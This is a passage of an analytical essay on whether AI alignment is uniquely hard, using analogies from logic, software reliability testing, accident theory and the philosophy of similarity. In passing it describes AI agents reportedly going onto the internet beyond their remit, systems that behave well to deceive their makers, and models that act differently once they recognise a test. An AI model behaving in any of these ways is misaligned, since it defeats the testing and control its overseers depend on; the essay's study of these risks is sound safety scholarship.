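Luci, a commenter on *But AI is Different*, describes itself as an autonomous AI agent and admits having a stake in the question. It replies that if we know too little to exempt AI from comparison with coerced populations or past technological panics, we also know too little to insist on the comparison. Luci thinks such wide uncertainty about very unequal stakes calls for caution.

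The first half of this reply is right, and Goodman's count gives a more general reason for it. If counting properties cannot show that AI is unlike past technologies, it cannot show that AI is like them either, so someone who calls AI "just another technology" has to defend their choice of properties as much as someone who calls it "unprecedented". Freitas-Groff's estimates also support the first half, since they varied enormously even though he took all of them from past cases. The second half needs more support, because people can be just as uncertain about whether a particular precaution would help.

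Another commenter, Vivek S, defends some of the exemptions in a reply to AgentMa. He thinks the record of earlier technologies is a good guide to how AI will spread through the economy, but a poor guide to whether it will automate all human-level mental work, because AI has a much clearer mechanism by which it could do so than electricity or television had. A claimed difference is harder to invent when it comes with a mechanism, since other people can check whether the mechanism exists.

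People can sometimes check claims about AI fairly soon. AgentMa wrote in May 2026 that current systems showed no recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build better AI. By November the evidence was mixed. Google DeepMind had reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, but one of its leaders, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called such improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International. So observation can settle the question raised by at least one of AgentMa's three examples. The charge of self-sealing is fairer when a claim concerns a distant superintelligence and implies nothing about anything people can build or test beforehand.

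### Exceptionalism as an excuse

Some critics object more to how companies can use this reasoning than to the reasoning itself. In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) use "AI exceptionalism" to mean treating AI as so new that it needs special governance, liability waivers and delayed accountability. They argue that people routinely invoke it to weaken or suspend ordinary legal obligations.

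Luccioni and LaCroix give the example of an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI had developed went onto the internet to examine datasets on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. They complain that describing the agents as "rogue" and "autonomous" recast a company's security failure as an unpredictable quirk of behaviour. A more ordinary approach would have been to examine the incident under the familiar rules on cybersecurity, product safety and corporate responsibility.

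Critics trace part of the problem to the word "AI", which can refer to a statistical method, a chatbot, a data centre or a superintelligence that nobody has built. The shared name lets people switch between these meanings without noticing. This criticism applies fairly strongly to the case for alignment's novelty, which is mostly about systems more capable than today's. Even if that case were sound, it would not excuse a company for what its current products do. If a company really could not predict its product's behaviour, it would, if anything, have more reason to take precautions before releasing it.

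None of this shows that the technical claim is false. People can misuse a true statement, and someone who thinks advanced AI is uniquely dangerous can also want its makers to answer under existing law for every failure.

The opposite slogan, that AI is nothing special, does not belong to one political side either. AEI's *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes*, from an American think tank, praises a Utah law under which using AI is no defence to a breach of consumer law. It also opposes special liability rules for AI, arguing that only large firms can afford to comply with them. The Cato Institute's *Artificial Intelligence* page responds to worries about a moratorium on state AI laws by observing that existing law already covers many cases of fraud and discrimination. So writers may deny that AI is exceptional either to hold companies to their old duties or to spare them new ones. Which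 position is right depends on what the existing duties cover and has little to do with how many fields resemble AI.

### Trivial and important at once

A house key is usually unlike any other key in the neighbourhood. This is trivial, since the same is true of the other keys. But the pattern of cuts that makes the key unique also determines which door it opens, which matters to anyone who is locked out.

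The triviality objection refutes the inference from "no other field has this combination" to "this field is exceptionally hard". It leaves open whether the listed properties cause trouble, alone or together. Adversarial pressure, one-shot stakes and opacity might make alignment extremely hard even if there is nothing remarkable about only one field having all three. If historians discovered that a forgotten field had faced all three, alignment would no longer be unique, but it would be no easier unless people in that field had found something that worked.

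## The view that a combination matters when it leaves no working method

People often cope with one difficulty by relying on the absence of another. Doctors don't fully understand how general anaesthetics work, but a drug can't deceive the people testing it, so the record of earlier patients is a good guide to the next one. An email company faces spammers who look for gaps in its filter, but each new trick does little harm, and the company's engineers can retrain the filter the next day. If a problem had all of these difficulties at once, people might have no working method left.

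On this view, a combination of difficulties matters when it leaves no working method, even if many other fields share the combination. The town that had to build its bridge without harming a colony of bats faced a new combination, but it could still use the existing methods because the piles held as well as before. Nobody seems to have published this view in full, so the version here is a reconstruction from arguments about AI, software reliability and industrial accidents.

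### Methods and what defeats them

A method's preconditions are what must be true of a problem for the method to work. Learning from failure, for instance, requires that someone survives the failure and can try again. A defeating property is a property of the problem that removes a precondition, as one-shot stakes do for learning from failure.

A combination of properties leaves no working method if, for every method on a given list, it contains at least one property that defeats that method. Mathematicians call such a combination a hitting set. The combination adds something to its parts if removing any one property would make at least one method work again.

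The three difficulties in the argument about alignment give a simple case:

| Method | Precondition | Defeating property |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from failure | people can try again | one-shot stakes |
| Representative testing | later cases resemble the tested ones | adversarial pressure |
| Calculating from known internals | the builders understand the parts | opacity |

Any two of these properties leave one working method, but all three together leave none. With adversarial pressure and one-shot stakes, proof remains. A spy whose message would get people killed if a clever enemy read it may get no second chance, but can use a one-time pad, a cipher that mathematicians have proved unbreakable if its key is random, secret and never reused. With one-shot stakes and opacity, testing remains, as it does for anaesthetics, because medicine gets many tries even though a patient gets one. With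 adversarial pressure and opacity, engineers can still learn from failure, as they do with a spam filter that nobody fully understands.

Suppose someone adds "built in California" to the list as a fourth property. Fewer fields will fit the longer list, but the new property doesn't rule out any method, and the other three already leave none that works. The triviality objection succeeded because anyone can lengthen a list until only one field fits it, whereas on this view a property counts only if it rules out a method.

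However, the answer depends heavily on what we put in each D(m). Suppose an adversary can also hide failures. Adversarial pressure then defeats learning from failure as well as testing, and together with opacity it leaves no working method even when the stakes are low. One-shot stakes would still make a failure worse, but they would no longer help to explain why the methods don't work. Someone who thinks that all three difficulties matter together therefore has to show that no two of them would be enough to defeat every method.

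### Versions of the argument about AI

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth (2022) makes this kind of argument about one method, iterative design. In most technical fields, people try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it until it works. Wentworth argues that we will probably survive if this also works for alignment, so researchers should concentrate on the cases where it doesn't. Two widely discussed cases are a sudden jump in AI capability, after which the first system has to be right, and a system that behaves well in order to deceive its makers.

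Wentworth also imagines a software executive who rewards developers for reducing the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers respond by making the software fail silently. He thinks that training AI on people's ratings of its behaviour has the same flaw, because it favours problems that the raters systematically miss. His historical example is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly. A laboratory test could not have revealed the harm, which took decades of large-scale use to appear.

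In both examples people could have tried again, but they didn't know they needed to. So more properties can defeat learning from failure than appear in the simple case. Failures can also stay hidden without any mind planning to hide them.

*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, an October 2025 post responding to Wentworth, starts with a fairly powerful AI that accepts correction in settings like those it was trained in. It considers whether people could improve this AI step by step until it accepts correction everywhere. According to the post, an attempt to build a superintelligence of this kind would probably fail, but the possibility is worth exploring. Even if Wentworth is right, the loss of one method doesn't rule out the others.

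Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, come closer to the full view. They check seven alignment techniques against seven failure modes, meaning conditions in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety. They mainly ask how far the techniques fail in the same conditions, but we can also use their results to look for a combination of conditions that threatens every technique.

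One such condition is dangerous generalization, in which a system learns to behave well in training but behaves badly elsewhere. It threatens six of the seven techniques. The exception is Scientist AI, a proposal to build systems that explain and predict things without pursuing goals. Scientist AI doesn't depend on alignment training, but Dung and Mai expect it to be much less capable than ordinary systems for the foreseeable future, so it fails if developers won't accept the lower capability. Dangerous generalization and unwillingness to make sacrifices for safety therefore threaten all seven techniques together, though neither does alone.

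Unwillingness to pay is a social condition, like some of the contrasts that Yudkowsky and Soares draw with nuclear weapons. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects might be better placed to pursue Scientist AI because they face less competitive pressure. So the same combination could leave a government with a working method but a company in a race without one. Dung and Mai leave safety evaluations, monitoring and governance out of their comparison, and they describe the whole analysis as exploratory.

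### Missing methods and partial defeat

Even a careful list of methods is probably incomplete. The simple case, for example, leaves out containment, which limits the damage from a failure without preventing it. People can also remove a difficulty rather than find a method that tolerates it, perhaps by making AI systems less opaque or keeping them too weak for any failure to be final. Showing that no method remains would require an argument that covers methods nobody has thought of, and such arguments are rare outside mathematics.

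A difficulty can also weaken a method without defeating it entirely. Ten years without a break-in are weaker evidence that a house is secure if there is a burglar about, but they are still some evidence, particularly if many burglars have tried to get in. Dung and Mai's failure modes are also probabilistic, so a technique that suffers from one may still work.

Several weakened methods may together be enough if they fail for different reasons. Dung and Mai give the example of ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1, where any one of them working would be enough for safety. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If the techniques always fail together, the chance is 0.1, the same as with a single technique.

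For this reason, Dung and Mai are interested in pairing debate with representation engineering. In debate, AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. In representation engineering, researchers find and alter the patterns inside an AI system that are linked to concepts such as honesty. Dung and Mai judge debate vulnerable to five of their seven conditions and representation engineering to two, with only dangerous generalization common to both. Nobody yet knows whether debate works in practice or whether the two techniques are compatible.

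Whether a method "works" depends partly on how likely failure is and how much risk people can accept. The same combination of difficulties may leave a good method for designing a website but none for designing a reactor. Cases from logic, software testing and the study of accidents show how much these complications matter.

### Mixed formulas in logic

In logic, we can sometimes rule out every fast method, including those nobody has discovered. The satisfiability problem is to decide whether we can make a formula true by setting each of its variables to true or false. The formulas here consist of clauses that must all hold. Each clause joins literals with "or" (∨), and a literal is a variable, such as x, or its negation, ¬x. For example, the clause (x ∨ ¬y) holds if x is true or y is false.

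With 100 variables there are 2¹⁰⁰ choices, far too many to try one by one. But much faster methods exist for some kinds of formula.

If every clause has two literals, we can read each clause as a pair of implications. The clause (x ∨ y) means that if x is false then y must be true, and if y is false then x must be true. The formula has no solution exactly when following the chains of implications shows that some variable must be false if it is true and true if it is false.

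A Horn clause has at most one positive literal, meaning a variable without ¬. For example, the clause (¬x ∨ ¬y ∨ z) means that if x and y are both true, then z must be true. When every clause is Horn, we start with all the variables false and make one true only when a clause forces us to. If this violates a clause with no positive literal, the formula has no solution; otherwise, the final values are a solution. *The Horn Non-Clausal Class and its Polynomiality* (2021) cites several algorithms that solve such formulas in linear time, meaning the time grows only in proportion to the formula's length.

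Suppose a formula contains both two-literal clauses and Horn clauses. The method of following implications in pairs fails on the longer clauses, and the Horn method fails on clauses with two positive literals. Some other method might still be fast on the mixture, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the formula's length. The usual way to show that there probably isn't such a method is a reduction, which turns a problem believed to be hard into this one.

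3-SAT is the satisfiability problem for formulas whose clauses each have three literals. It is NP-complete, which means we can check a proposed solution quickly, and a fast method for finding solutions would give us fast methods for every other problem whose solutions we can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe no fast method for 3-SAT exists.

The reduction has only two steps:

1. For each variable x in the formula, introduce a new variable x′ and add the clauses (x ∨ x′) and (¬x ∨ ¬x′). Together they force x′ to be the opposite of x.
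2. In the original clauses, replace every positive x with ¬x′. For example, (x ∨ y ∨ ¬z) becomes (¬x′ ∨ ¬y′ ∨ ¬z).

The original clauses now have no positive literals, so they are all Horn, and each added clause has two literals. The new formula has a solution exactly when the old one did, and it is only modestly longer. A fast method for the mixture would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly. Since a solution to a mixed formula is also quick to check, the mixture is NP-complete.

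This example fits the model of defeating properties very well. The Horn method still works on formulas with long clauses, provided that every clause is Horn. If some clauses have two positive literals, the two-literal method still works, provided that no clause has more than two literals. When formulas can have both properties, no fast method exists for all of them unless 3-SAT has one too.

A formula can also combine easy parts without being designed to. *Polynomial-time satisfiability for a special case of Positive∧Negative* (2026) points out that every 3-SAT formula is a mixture of Horn clauses and "anti-Horn" clauses, which have at most one negative literal. Every three-literal clause is one or the other because it can't contain both two positive and two negative literals. Formulas made only of anti-Horn clauses are also easy to solve.

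The list of easy kinds of formula is unusually well understood, and nobody has a comparable list of all the ways to make a machine safe. *Backdoors to Satisfaction* (2011) reports that, by a theorem of Schaefer's, we can define only five maximal easy classes by restricting which clauses a formula may contain. Each class requires every clause to meet one condition: it is Horn, is anti-Horn, has at most two literals, has a negative literal, or has a positive literal. The last two classes are easy because we can satisfy the formula by making every variable false or every variable true, respectively.

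Even in logic, some mixtures are easy to solve. *The Recognition of Simple-Triangle Graphs and of Linear-Interval Orders is Polynomial* (2012) describes "gradually mixed" formulas, which contain both two-literal and three-literal clauses but can be solved in linear time. Such a formula must include certain extra two-literal clauses, and it needs more of them when its two parts share more variables. NP-completeness is a property of a whole class of formulas, and many formulas in that class may be easy.

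This is a problem for the model, which assumes that adding properties can only rule out methods. In a gradually mixed formula, an additional property makes a method usable again. Alignment might also have helpful properties, such as the control that builders might one day have over an AI's thinking. Someone who considered only the difficulties would miss any method that depended on these helpful properties.

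### One failure in a billion hours

Software engineers have faced a similar problem with computers that control aircraft and reactors. Such software may have to be extremely reliable, and testing, the obvious way to show that it is, can take too long to be practical.

Suppose a program fails at a constant average rate of λ times an hour. The probability that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). To be 95% confident that λ is no more than 10⁻⁹, we need a test so long that a program with exactly that rate would pass it only 5% of the time. Setting e^(−λt) equal to 0.05 gives t = ln 20 ÷ 10⁻⁹, or about 3 × 10⁹ hours without a failure. If the program fails once during the test, we need about 4.7 × 10⁹ hours instead. The required time falls quickly as the standard gets lower:

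| Highest acceptable failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed | One copy | One hundred copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 months | 30 hours |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 3,400 years |

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reach the same conclusion by a slightly different calculation, then consider ways to avoid it. One is to measure how a program improves as engineers remove bugs, and extrapolate. In an earlier experiment, one program's chance of failing on a given input fell from 0.98 after engineers removed one bug to about 0.0008 after they removed six. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to make the program reliable enough, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000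 years.

Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. Suppose each version fails once in a million runs and runs once a second. If the versions fail independently, the system has about a one in a hundred million chance of failing in an hour. Butler and Finelli calculate that without independence, the chance could be anywhere from zero to about 1%.

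Engineers can't establish independence by testing either, because versions may share faults that show up too rarely for tests to catch. If two versions make an error together once in ten million hours, a century of testing will probably not reveal it. At ordinary levels of reliability, Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more coincident errors than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli note that programming errors come from human reasoning, so separate teams may make the same mistakes. Dung and Mai's hope of combining many imperfect techniques faces a similar difficulty.

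Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs in real use but can be tested quickly. Their example is a system that must have no more than a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, where each test takes a tenth of a second. The expected test time is over a million years if the system receives ten inputs a second in real use, about 16 months if it receives one a day, and 16 days if it receives one a month. They doubt that this helps much with real-time systems such as flight controls, which need frequent inputs.

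So the high standard and the fast inputs defeat testing only together, which statisticians would call an interaction. Testing can show that a system with slow inputs meets the high standard, or that one with fast inputs meets a lower standard, but it can't show that a system with fast inputs meets the high standard. To include such cases, we have to let D(m) contain sets of properties as well as single ones. A combination then leaves no working method if, for each method, it contains either a single defeating property or every member of some defeating set.

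Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that software reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, but that doing so is unlikely to be practical in every case. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a software standard that gives no guidance on predicting reliability from data about a program's development, because the available methods did not deserve confidence.

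This concerns whether anyone can demonstrate such reliability by testing, not whether software can be that reliable. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, observe that developers of the most critical software don't usually demonstrate rigorously that it meets its numerical requirements. Butler and Finelli expected engineers to keep using such software. They thought any choice between redundant versions and formal verification (mathematical proof that a program meets its specification) would have to rest on extrapolation or non-experimental reasoning.

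The same distinction applies to alignment. A combination of difficulties might leave people with methods that produce aligned systems but no method for telling beforehand which systems are aligned. That would be a serious problem, but a different one from being unable to build aligned systems.

One-shot stakes may therefore do more harm than the simple case suggests, because besides preventing people from learning from failure, they raise the standard that every other method has to meet. Testing that is good enough for a product its maker can recall may be useless when people can't recover from the first serious failure. If the standard is high enough, one-shot stakes and opacity could leave no working method even without an adversary, much as adversarial pressure and opacity were enough once failures were hidden. Both pairs include opacity, because nothing else in the simple case prevents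 calculation, so research that made AI systems less opaque might restore a method in either case.

### Accidents in complex systems

In *Normal Accidents* (1999; first published in 1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that two properties of a system, interactive complexity and tight coupling, can place incompatible demands on the people who run it. A system is interactively complex when its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can easily see. It is tightly coupled when processes happen fast, people can't easily stop them or isolate a failed part, and there is little slack in supplies or staff.

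One of his examples is the tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis*, which scraped a sunken wreck in the Mississippi that some charts showed in the wrong place. Oil seeped into the pump room, where the heat made it flow faster, and then leaked past a shaft into the engine room, where it evaporated and exploded. When trained firefighters later opened a door, three empty gas tanks stored just inside blew up. The firefighters thought the oil was producing explosive gas and gave up on that part of the ship. No sensible safety rule would have prevented each of these events, because nobody knew beforehand where the next fire would be.

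A complex system needs decentralized control, because operators on the spot must be free to work out what has happened and depart from the manual. If the system is also tightly coupled, it needs centralized control too, because operators must carry out a planned response immediately and without question. Perrow saw the need for both kinds of control but found no way to combine them.

Perrow's chart of industries fits the model. Dams are tightly coupled but fairly simple, so the people in charge can plan their responses. Universities are complex but loosely coupled, so their staff have time to improvise. Nuclear plants, chemical plants and space missions are both complex and tightly coupled. Tight coupling rules out local improvisation and complexity rules out central planning, so only systems with both properties have neither method available. Perrow concluded that some accidents in such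 systems are inevitable, or "normal", though they may be rare.

The properties can be matters of degree here too. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators kept the coolant circulating with two pumps not designed to cool a reactor core. One soon failed, but the other ran for days, until natural circulation could take over. The plant's tight coupling limited improvisation but still left a little room for it.

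Other researchers answered Perrow by looking for organizations that succeed where he would expect trouble. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts studied flight operations on aircraft carriers in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), and related work covered air traffic control and power grid management. This research suggested that some complex, tightly coupled organizations have very few accidents, partly because a shared culture of reliability lets them centralize and decentralize control at once, which Perrow could find no method for doing. If everyone has absorbed the same priorities and training, leaders can trust people on the spot to use their own judgement.

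Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, reply that the organizations in these studies lacked the properties that worried Perrow. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft well apart, so there is usually time to correct a mistake. In peacetime, aircraft carriers can delay or divert flights. The high-reliability researchers had written that people in these organizations know almost everything technical about their work, which is hard to reconcile with interactive complexity. Perrow also puts airways among the simpler systems on his chart.

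Dulac and colleagues are probably right on this point, and the successes do little to refute Perrow. But their reply also shows how hard his claim is to test. If researchers conclude that every safe organization must have been loosely coupled, no safe organization can count against the theory. A fair test would require measuring coupling and complexity before looking at the accident record.

Dulac and colleagues also think Perrow was too pessimistic, because he considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy. They agree that adding backup parts can make matters worse. In 1966, a piece of zirconium added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But engineers can also replace a hazardous material with a harmless one, simplify a design, or install interlocks that prevent dangerous sequences of actions. They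 can also provide safeguards, such as lifeboats, without foreseeing every way a ship might sink.

Perrow's list of remedies was therefore too short, and people can sometimes change the properties themselves. He recognized that better organization and technology had made air traffic control less complex and less tightly coupled. Dulac and colleagues think that simpler, less tightly coupled designs can usually achieve the same basic goals, with some loss of efficiency or function. If a combination really leaves no working method, that may be a reason to build something else.

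## How to choose which properties count

Any comparison between alignment and another field starts from a list of properties. People who think alignment's combination of difficulties is new and important need a reason for listing adversarial pressure, one-shot stakes and opacity, beyond the fact that these three make alignment look unusual. People who raise the triviality objection doubt that anyone has such a reason. Looking for defeating properties does provide a principle for choosing the list, but a critic could ask why that principle is better than another.

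Philosophers and statisticians have argued about this choice since the nineteenth century, mostly without AI in mind. They have tried to settle it by appealing to people's purposes, to divisions in nature, to the requirements of a good analogy, to statistics and to causes.

### Pilots and passengers

Goodman argued that counting properties can never show that one pair of things is more alike than another, but he didn't think ordinary comparisons were useless. His example in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* is baggage at an airport check-in. A spectator may notice the bags' shape, size, colour and make. The pilot cares more about their weight, and the passengers about their destination and ownership. If one of two matching black suitcases is going to Lima and the other to Oslo, they are nearly identical to the spectator but not to their owners. None of these people is mistaken about which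 bags are alike, because each is comparing them for a different purpose.

Goodman also imagined three glasses, the first two filled with colourless liquid and the third with bright red liquid. The first two look more alike, but the first holds water, the second hydrochloric acid, and the third water with a drop of vegetable dye. A thirsty person should group the first with the third.

John Stuart Mill argued in 1843 that a property's importance depends on the purpose of the classification. According to Khalidi's *Naturalizing Kinds*, Mill observed that zoologists sort fossils into families like those of living species, while geologists sort the same fossils by period. He thought even the answer to "Is a whale a fish?" depends on why we are asking.

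The three properties are a sensible choice for asking whether familiar safety methods will work on advanced AI, because they affect whether people can trust a test, learn from a failure or calculate what a system will do. An insurer would want a different list, which might include how many companies could cause a disaster and whether any of them could pay for it. A legislator would care about venture funding and public opinion, which Yudkowsky and Soares include in their contrasts with nuclear weapons but which make little difference to an engineer.

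But knowing our purpose doesn't tell us which properties bear on it. The thirsty person knows what they want and can still pick the acid. Two engineers who both want to know whether testing will work can disagree about whether opacity matters. People can also adjust their purpose to suit the answer they want. Someone who wants alignment to look ordinary could claim to be interested in how to organize large research programmes, for which the Apollo programme is a good comparison.

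Goodman also noticed that once we say in what respect two things are similar, the word "similar" adds nothing. "Alignment and cryptography are similar in facing adversaries" means only that both face adversaries. We could therefore drop the question of how much alignment resembles other fields and ask what follows from each of its properties.

### Natural properties and kinds

Some philosophers think that certain ways of sorting things are better than others, whatever anyone's purposes are. David Lewis distinguished abundant properties from sparse ones. Blumson (2018) explains in *Two Conceptions of Similarity* that there is an abundant property for every class of possible things, however odd the class. Ravens and writing desks share the property of being either a raven or a writing desk, but this does not make them at all alike. Sparse properties are the ones that do make things alike. If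 only these count, Goodman's result no longer follows.

*Natural Kinds* (Quine, 1969) starts from a puzzle about evidence. A black raven supports the claim that all ravens are black, which is logically equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens". A green leaf should therefore support the claim too, yet hardly anyone would study ravens by looking at leaves. Quine restricted such support to claims about kinds, and held that ravens form a kind but non-ravens do not. The same restriction would rule out the recipe for making beekeeping unique, which counted the absence of a property as a property. For example, bridge-building, beekeeping and dentistry all lack an adversary, but it is hard to see what their successes would jointly be evidence for.

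Quine also thought that people's standards of similarity improve as they learn more. Colour is striking to us but matters little in physics. In a mature science, researchers replace general similarity with more exact comparisons. Chemists can compare the molecules in two samples, for example, and biologists can compare the ancestry or genes of two organisms.

Khalidi also describes Richard Boyd's proposal that the properties of a natural kind occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. Members of a species, for example, share many features largely because they interbreed. Someone who learns a few of these features can therefore predict others, even though some members lack some of them. By contrast, Khalidi's category of "aquarium fish" includes lionfish but not cod, and there is nothing more to discover about its members beyond the fact that people like to keep them in tanks.

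Adversarial pressure meets this standard quite well. Burglars, spammers and codebreakers have little in common on the surface, but they all search for gaps in defences. As a result, a good record is a less reliable guide to the future, the weakest defence matters more than the average one, and attacks change when the defences do.

The category may still need revision. Biologists first defined vertebrates as animals with a spinal column but now rely mainly on common descent, so the group includes a few animals without one. Similarly, adversarial pressure might be one case of a broader process that selects for whatever failures the checks miss. In Wentworth's example, an executive rewarded software developers for having fewer error messages, and they produced hidden failures without anyone intending to deceive the executive.

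Opacity is more doubtful as a natural property, because it depends on what people know. A good enough textbook could make a system less opaque without changing the system. One-shot stakes are the most doubtful. A parachute jump, a Mars landing and the deflection of an asteroid share little except that nobody can repeat them after a failure. *Natural Kinds*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, gives a similar category as an example of an arbitrary class, "things to take from one's home during a fire".

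But that class matters a great deal if the house is on fire, and one-shot stakes matter if a method depends on learning from mistakes. A property can therefore be unnatural and still decide whether a method works. We also have no mature science of difficult problems to correct our first impressions of which fields are alike, as chemists' knowledge of molecules does for substances. Even philosophers who accept that some classifications are better than others doubt that they can draw a sharp line. Hacking (2007), in *Natural Kinds*, held that some classifications are more natural than others but that there is no such thing as a natural kind. Blumson is sympathetic to the idea that no single set of properties could do everything philosophers want sparse properties to do, including explaining both likeness and causation.

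### Snails, lifts and cranes

In 1932 the House of Lords found a ginger beer manufacturer liable to a consumer who fell ill because there was a dead snail in the bottle. The court argued that the manufacturer could have foreseen the harm and the consumer had no chance to examine the product. Courts extended this principle to an engineering firm whose careless repairs caused a lift to collapse. They did not apply it when a defective crane injured a workman, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about its defects.

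The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) uses court cases involving a crane, a lift and a bottle of ginger beer to introduce a long dispute over what a good argument from analogy requires. A crane is more like a lift than a bottle of ginger beer is, but this made no difference to the courts, which asked whether the reason for the first decision also applied to the new case.

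John Maynard Keynes divided the features of two cases into three groups, and the philosopher Mary Hesse later built on his terms. The positive analogy consists of the features we know the cases share, and the negative analogy consists of their known differences. The neutral analogy consists of features of the first case that the second may or may not share. Engineers test both bridges and AI systems before people rely on them, so this feature belongs to the positive analogy. Some AI models can distinguish a test from real use, which belongs to the negative analogy. The neutral analogy is large because much about how AI models work is still unknown.

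Comparing the sizes of these groups doesn't work. Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as", applied to swans, obeys the same logical rules as "has the same length as", applied to lines. Swans of the same colour often gather in one place, but this gives us no reason to expect lines of the same length to do so.

A shared feature can even weaken an argument from analogy. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, so perhaps simple organisms could live on Mars. Present-day Mars is freezing cold, like Antarctica, while ancient Mars was probably warmer. But the argument is stronger for ancient Mars, because cold makes life harder.

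Hesse proposed three requirements for an argument from analogy. The two cases must share observable features, those features must be causally connected to the one we want to infer, and the known differences must not include anything essential to that connection. The encyclopedia describes these requirements as helpful but too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve features that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, such as its colour and crooked path, and predicted that metal points would attract it. His argument was good even though nobody knew of a causal connection between those features and the attraction. What is essential also depends on the argument, since rectangles and boxes differ in many ways that matter for some purposes and not for others.

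Paul Bartha therefore begins with the argument rather than the objects being compared. He requires a clear connection between the shared features and the conclusion in the first case, and reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the second, with no critical difference preventing it. Suppose we know that a square has the largest area of any rectangle with a given perimeter, and conjecture that a cube has the largest volume of any box with a given surface area. We should check whether the proof for rectangles uses anything that is missing in three dimensions, and ignore other differences between rectangles and boxes.

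We can treat safety methods in the same way. Engineers can trust a load test on a bridge because later lorries press on the deck much as the test lorries did, and because the deck responds to weight the same way whether or not anyone is watching. The second reason doesn't hold for a model that behaves differently when it recognizes a test, so adversarial pressure is a critical difference. Opacity isn't critical to this argument, because engineers can test a bridge without understanding steel, but it is critical to the argument that engineers can calculate an AI's behaviour because they can calculate a spacecraft's path.

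So Bartha's approach produces a separate list of alignment's properties for each method, depending on why the method worked elsewhere, and people often don't know why. Researchers who agree that aircraft carriers have few accidents disagree about whether a shared culture or plenty of slack is responsible. The philosopher John Norton goes further and argues that no general rule can identify good analogies, because each depends on local facts that someone has to investigate. According to the encyclopedia, if he is right, we have no useful way to evaluate most analogies.

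An argument can also meet Bartha's conditions and still be too weak to act on. Many analogies aim only to show that an idea is worth investigating. Franklin's argument was good enough for that, and he concluded that someone should do the experiment. If nobody has found a critical difference between an AI system and the systems on which a safety method worked, the method may be worth trying. Relying on it when failure would be final requires a stronger argument, especially if the system is too opaque for anyone to have looked for differences properly.

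### The narrowest class

A statistician might prefer to ask how often a method has succeeded in similar cases. Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class of cases for which we have reliable figures. For instance, an insurer estimating how likely a fifty-year-old smoker is to die this year should use figures for fifty-year-old smokers rather than for everyone aged fifty.

This advice fails when the available classes overlap and neither contains the other. Thorn's *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem* gives the example of Robert, who lives in a south-facing flat on the third floor. We know that 60% of people in the building's south-facing flats own a car and 40% of people on the third floor do, but we have no figure for people in south-facing flats on the third floor. Reichenbach thought we could draw no conclusion about whether Robert owns a car until we had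 that figure.

Thorn thinks we often can. If the two frequencies are p and q, he proposes an estimate of pq ÷ (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)), which for Robert comes to 50%. This seems reasonable, since one frequency is as far above 50% as the other is below it. However, the rule works less well for difficulties. Suppose a method succeeds in 80% of fields with adversaries and 70% of opaque ones. Thorn's formula gives about 90% for fields with both properties. If the method succeeds in 95% of all fields, each property is associated with a lower success rate, and it would be odd for the two together to be less of an obstacle than either alone.

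A case belongs to many classes with different frequencies, a general difficulty known as the reference class problem. It is why Freitas-Groff could get such different extinction rates by comparing AI with a newly intelligent species and with past scares. The philosopher Alan Hájek has argued that versions of the problem affect all the main accounts of probability, though many people think it arises only for those who define probability as frequency.

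Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, distinguish estimating one individual probability from making many predictions together, and argue that scale helps mitigate the reference class problem. For example, a hospital that forecasts outcomes for thousands of patients can compare its forecasts with what happened and correct them for groups where they were too high or too low. Nobody can check and correct forecasts this way for the first AI system capable of taking over.

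Reichenbach's advice also leaves open which properties we should use to narrow a class. Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, offers a test while criticizing an earlier theory that explaining an event means showing it was to be expected. John Jones takes vitamin C for a cold and recovers within a week, as almost everyone who takes it does. But so does almost everyone who doesn't take it, so the vitamin explains nothing. Likewise, a man who takes his wife's birth control pills doesn't become pregnant, but neither does a man who doesn't take them.

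In Salmon's terms, a property C is relevant to an outcome B within a class A only if P(B | A and C) differs from P(B | A), meaning that the outcome has a different probability among members with the property than in the class as a whole. The bats near the town's bridge fail this test, because builders who have to protect bats are just as likely to succeed with piles. Adversarial pressure, one-shot stakes and opacity would each pass if the usual methods had a different success rate in fields with that property. This seems likely, but nobody has collected the figures.

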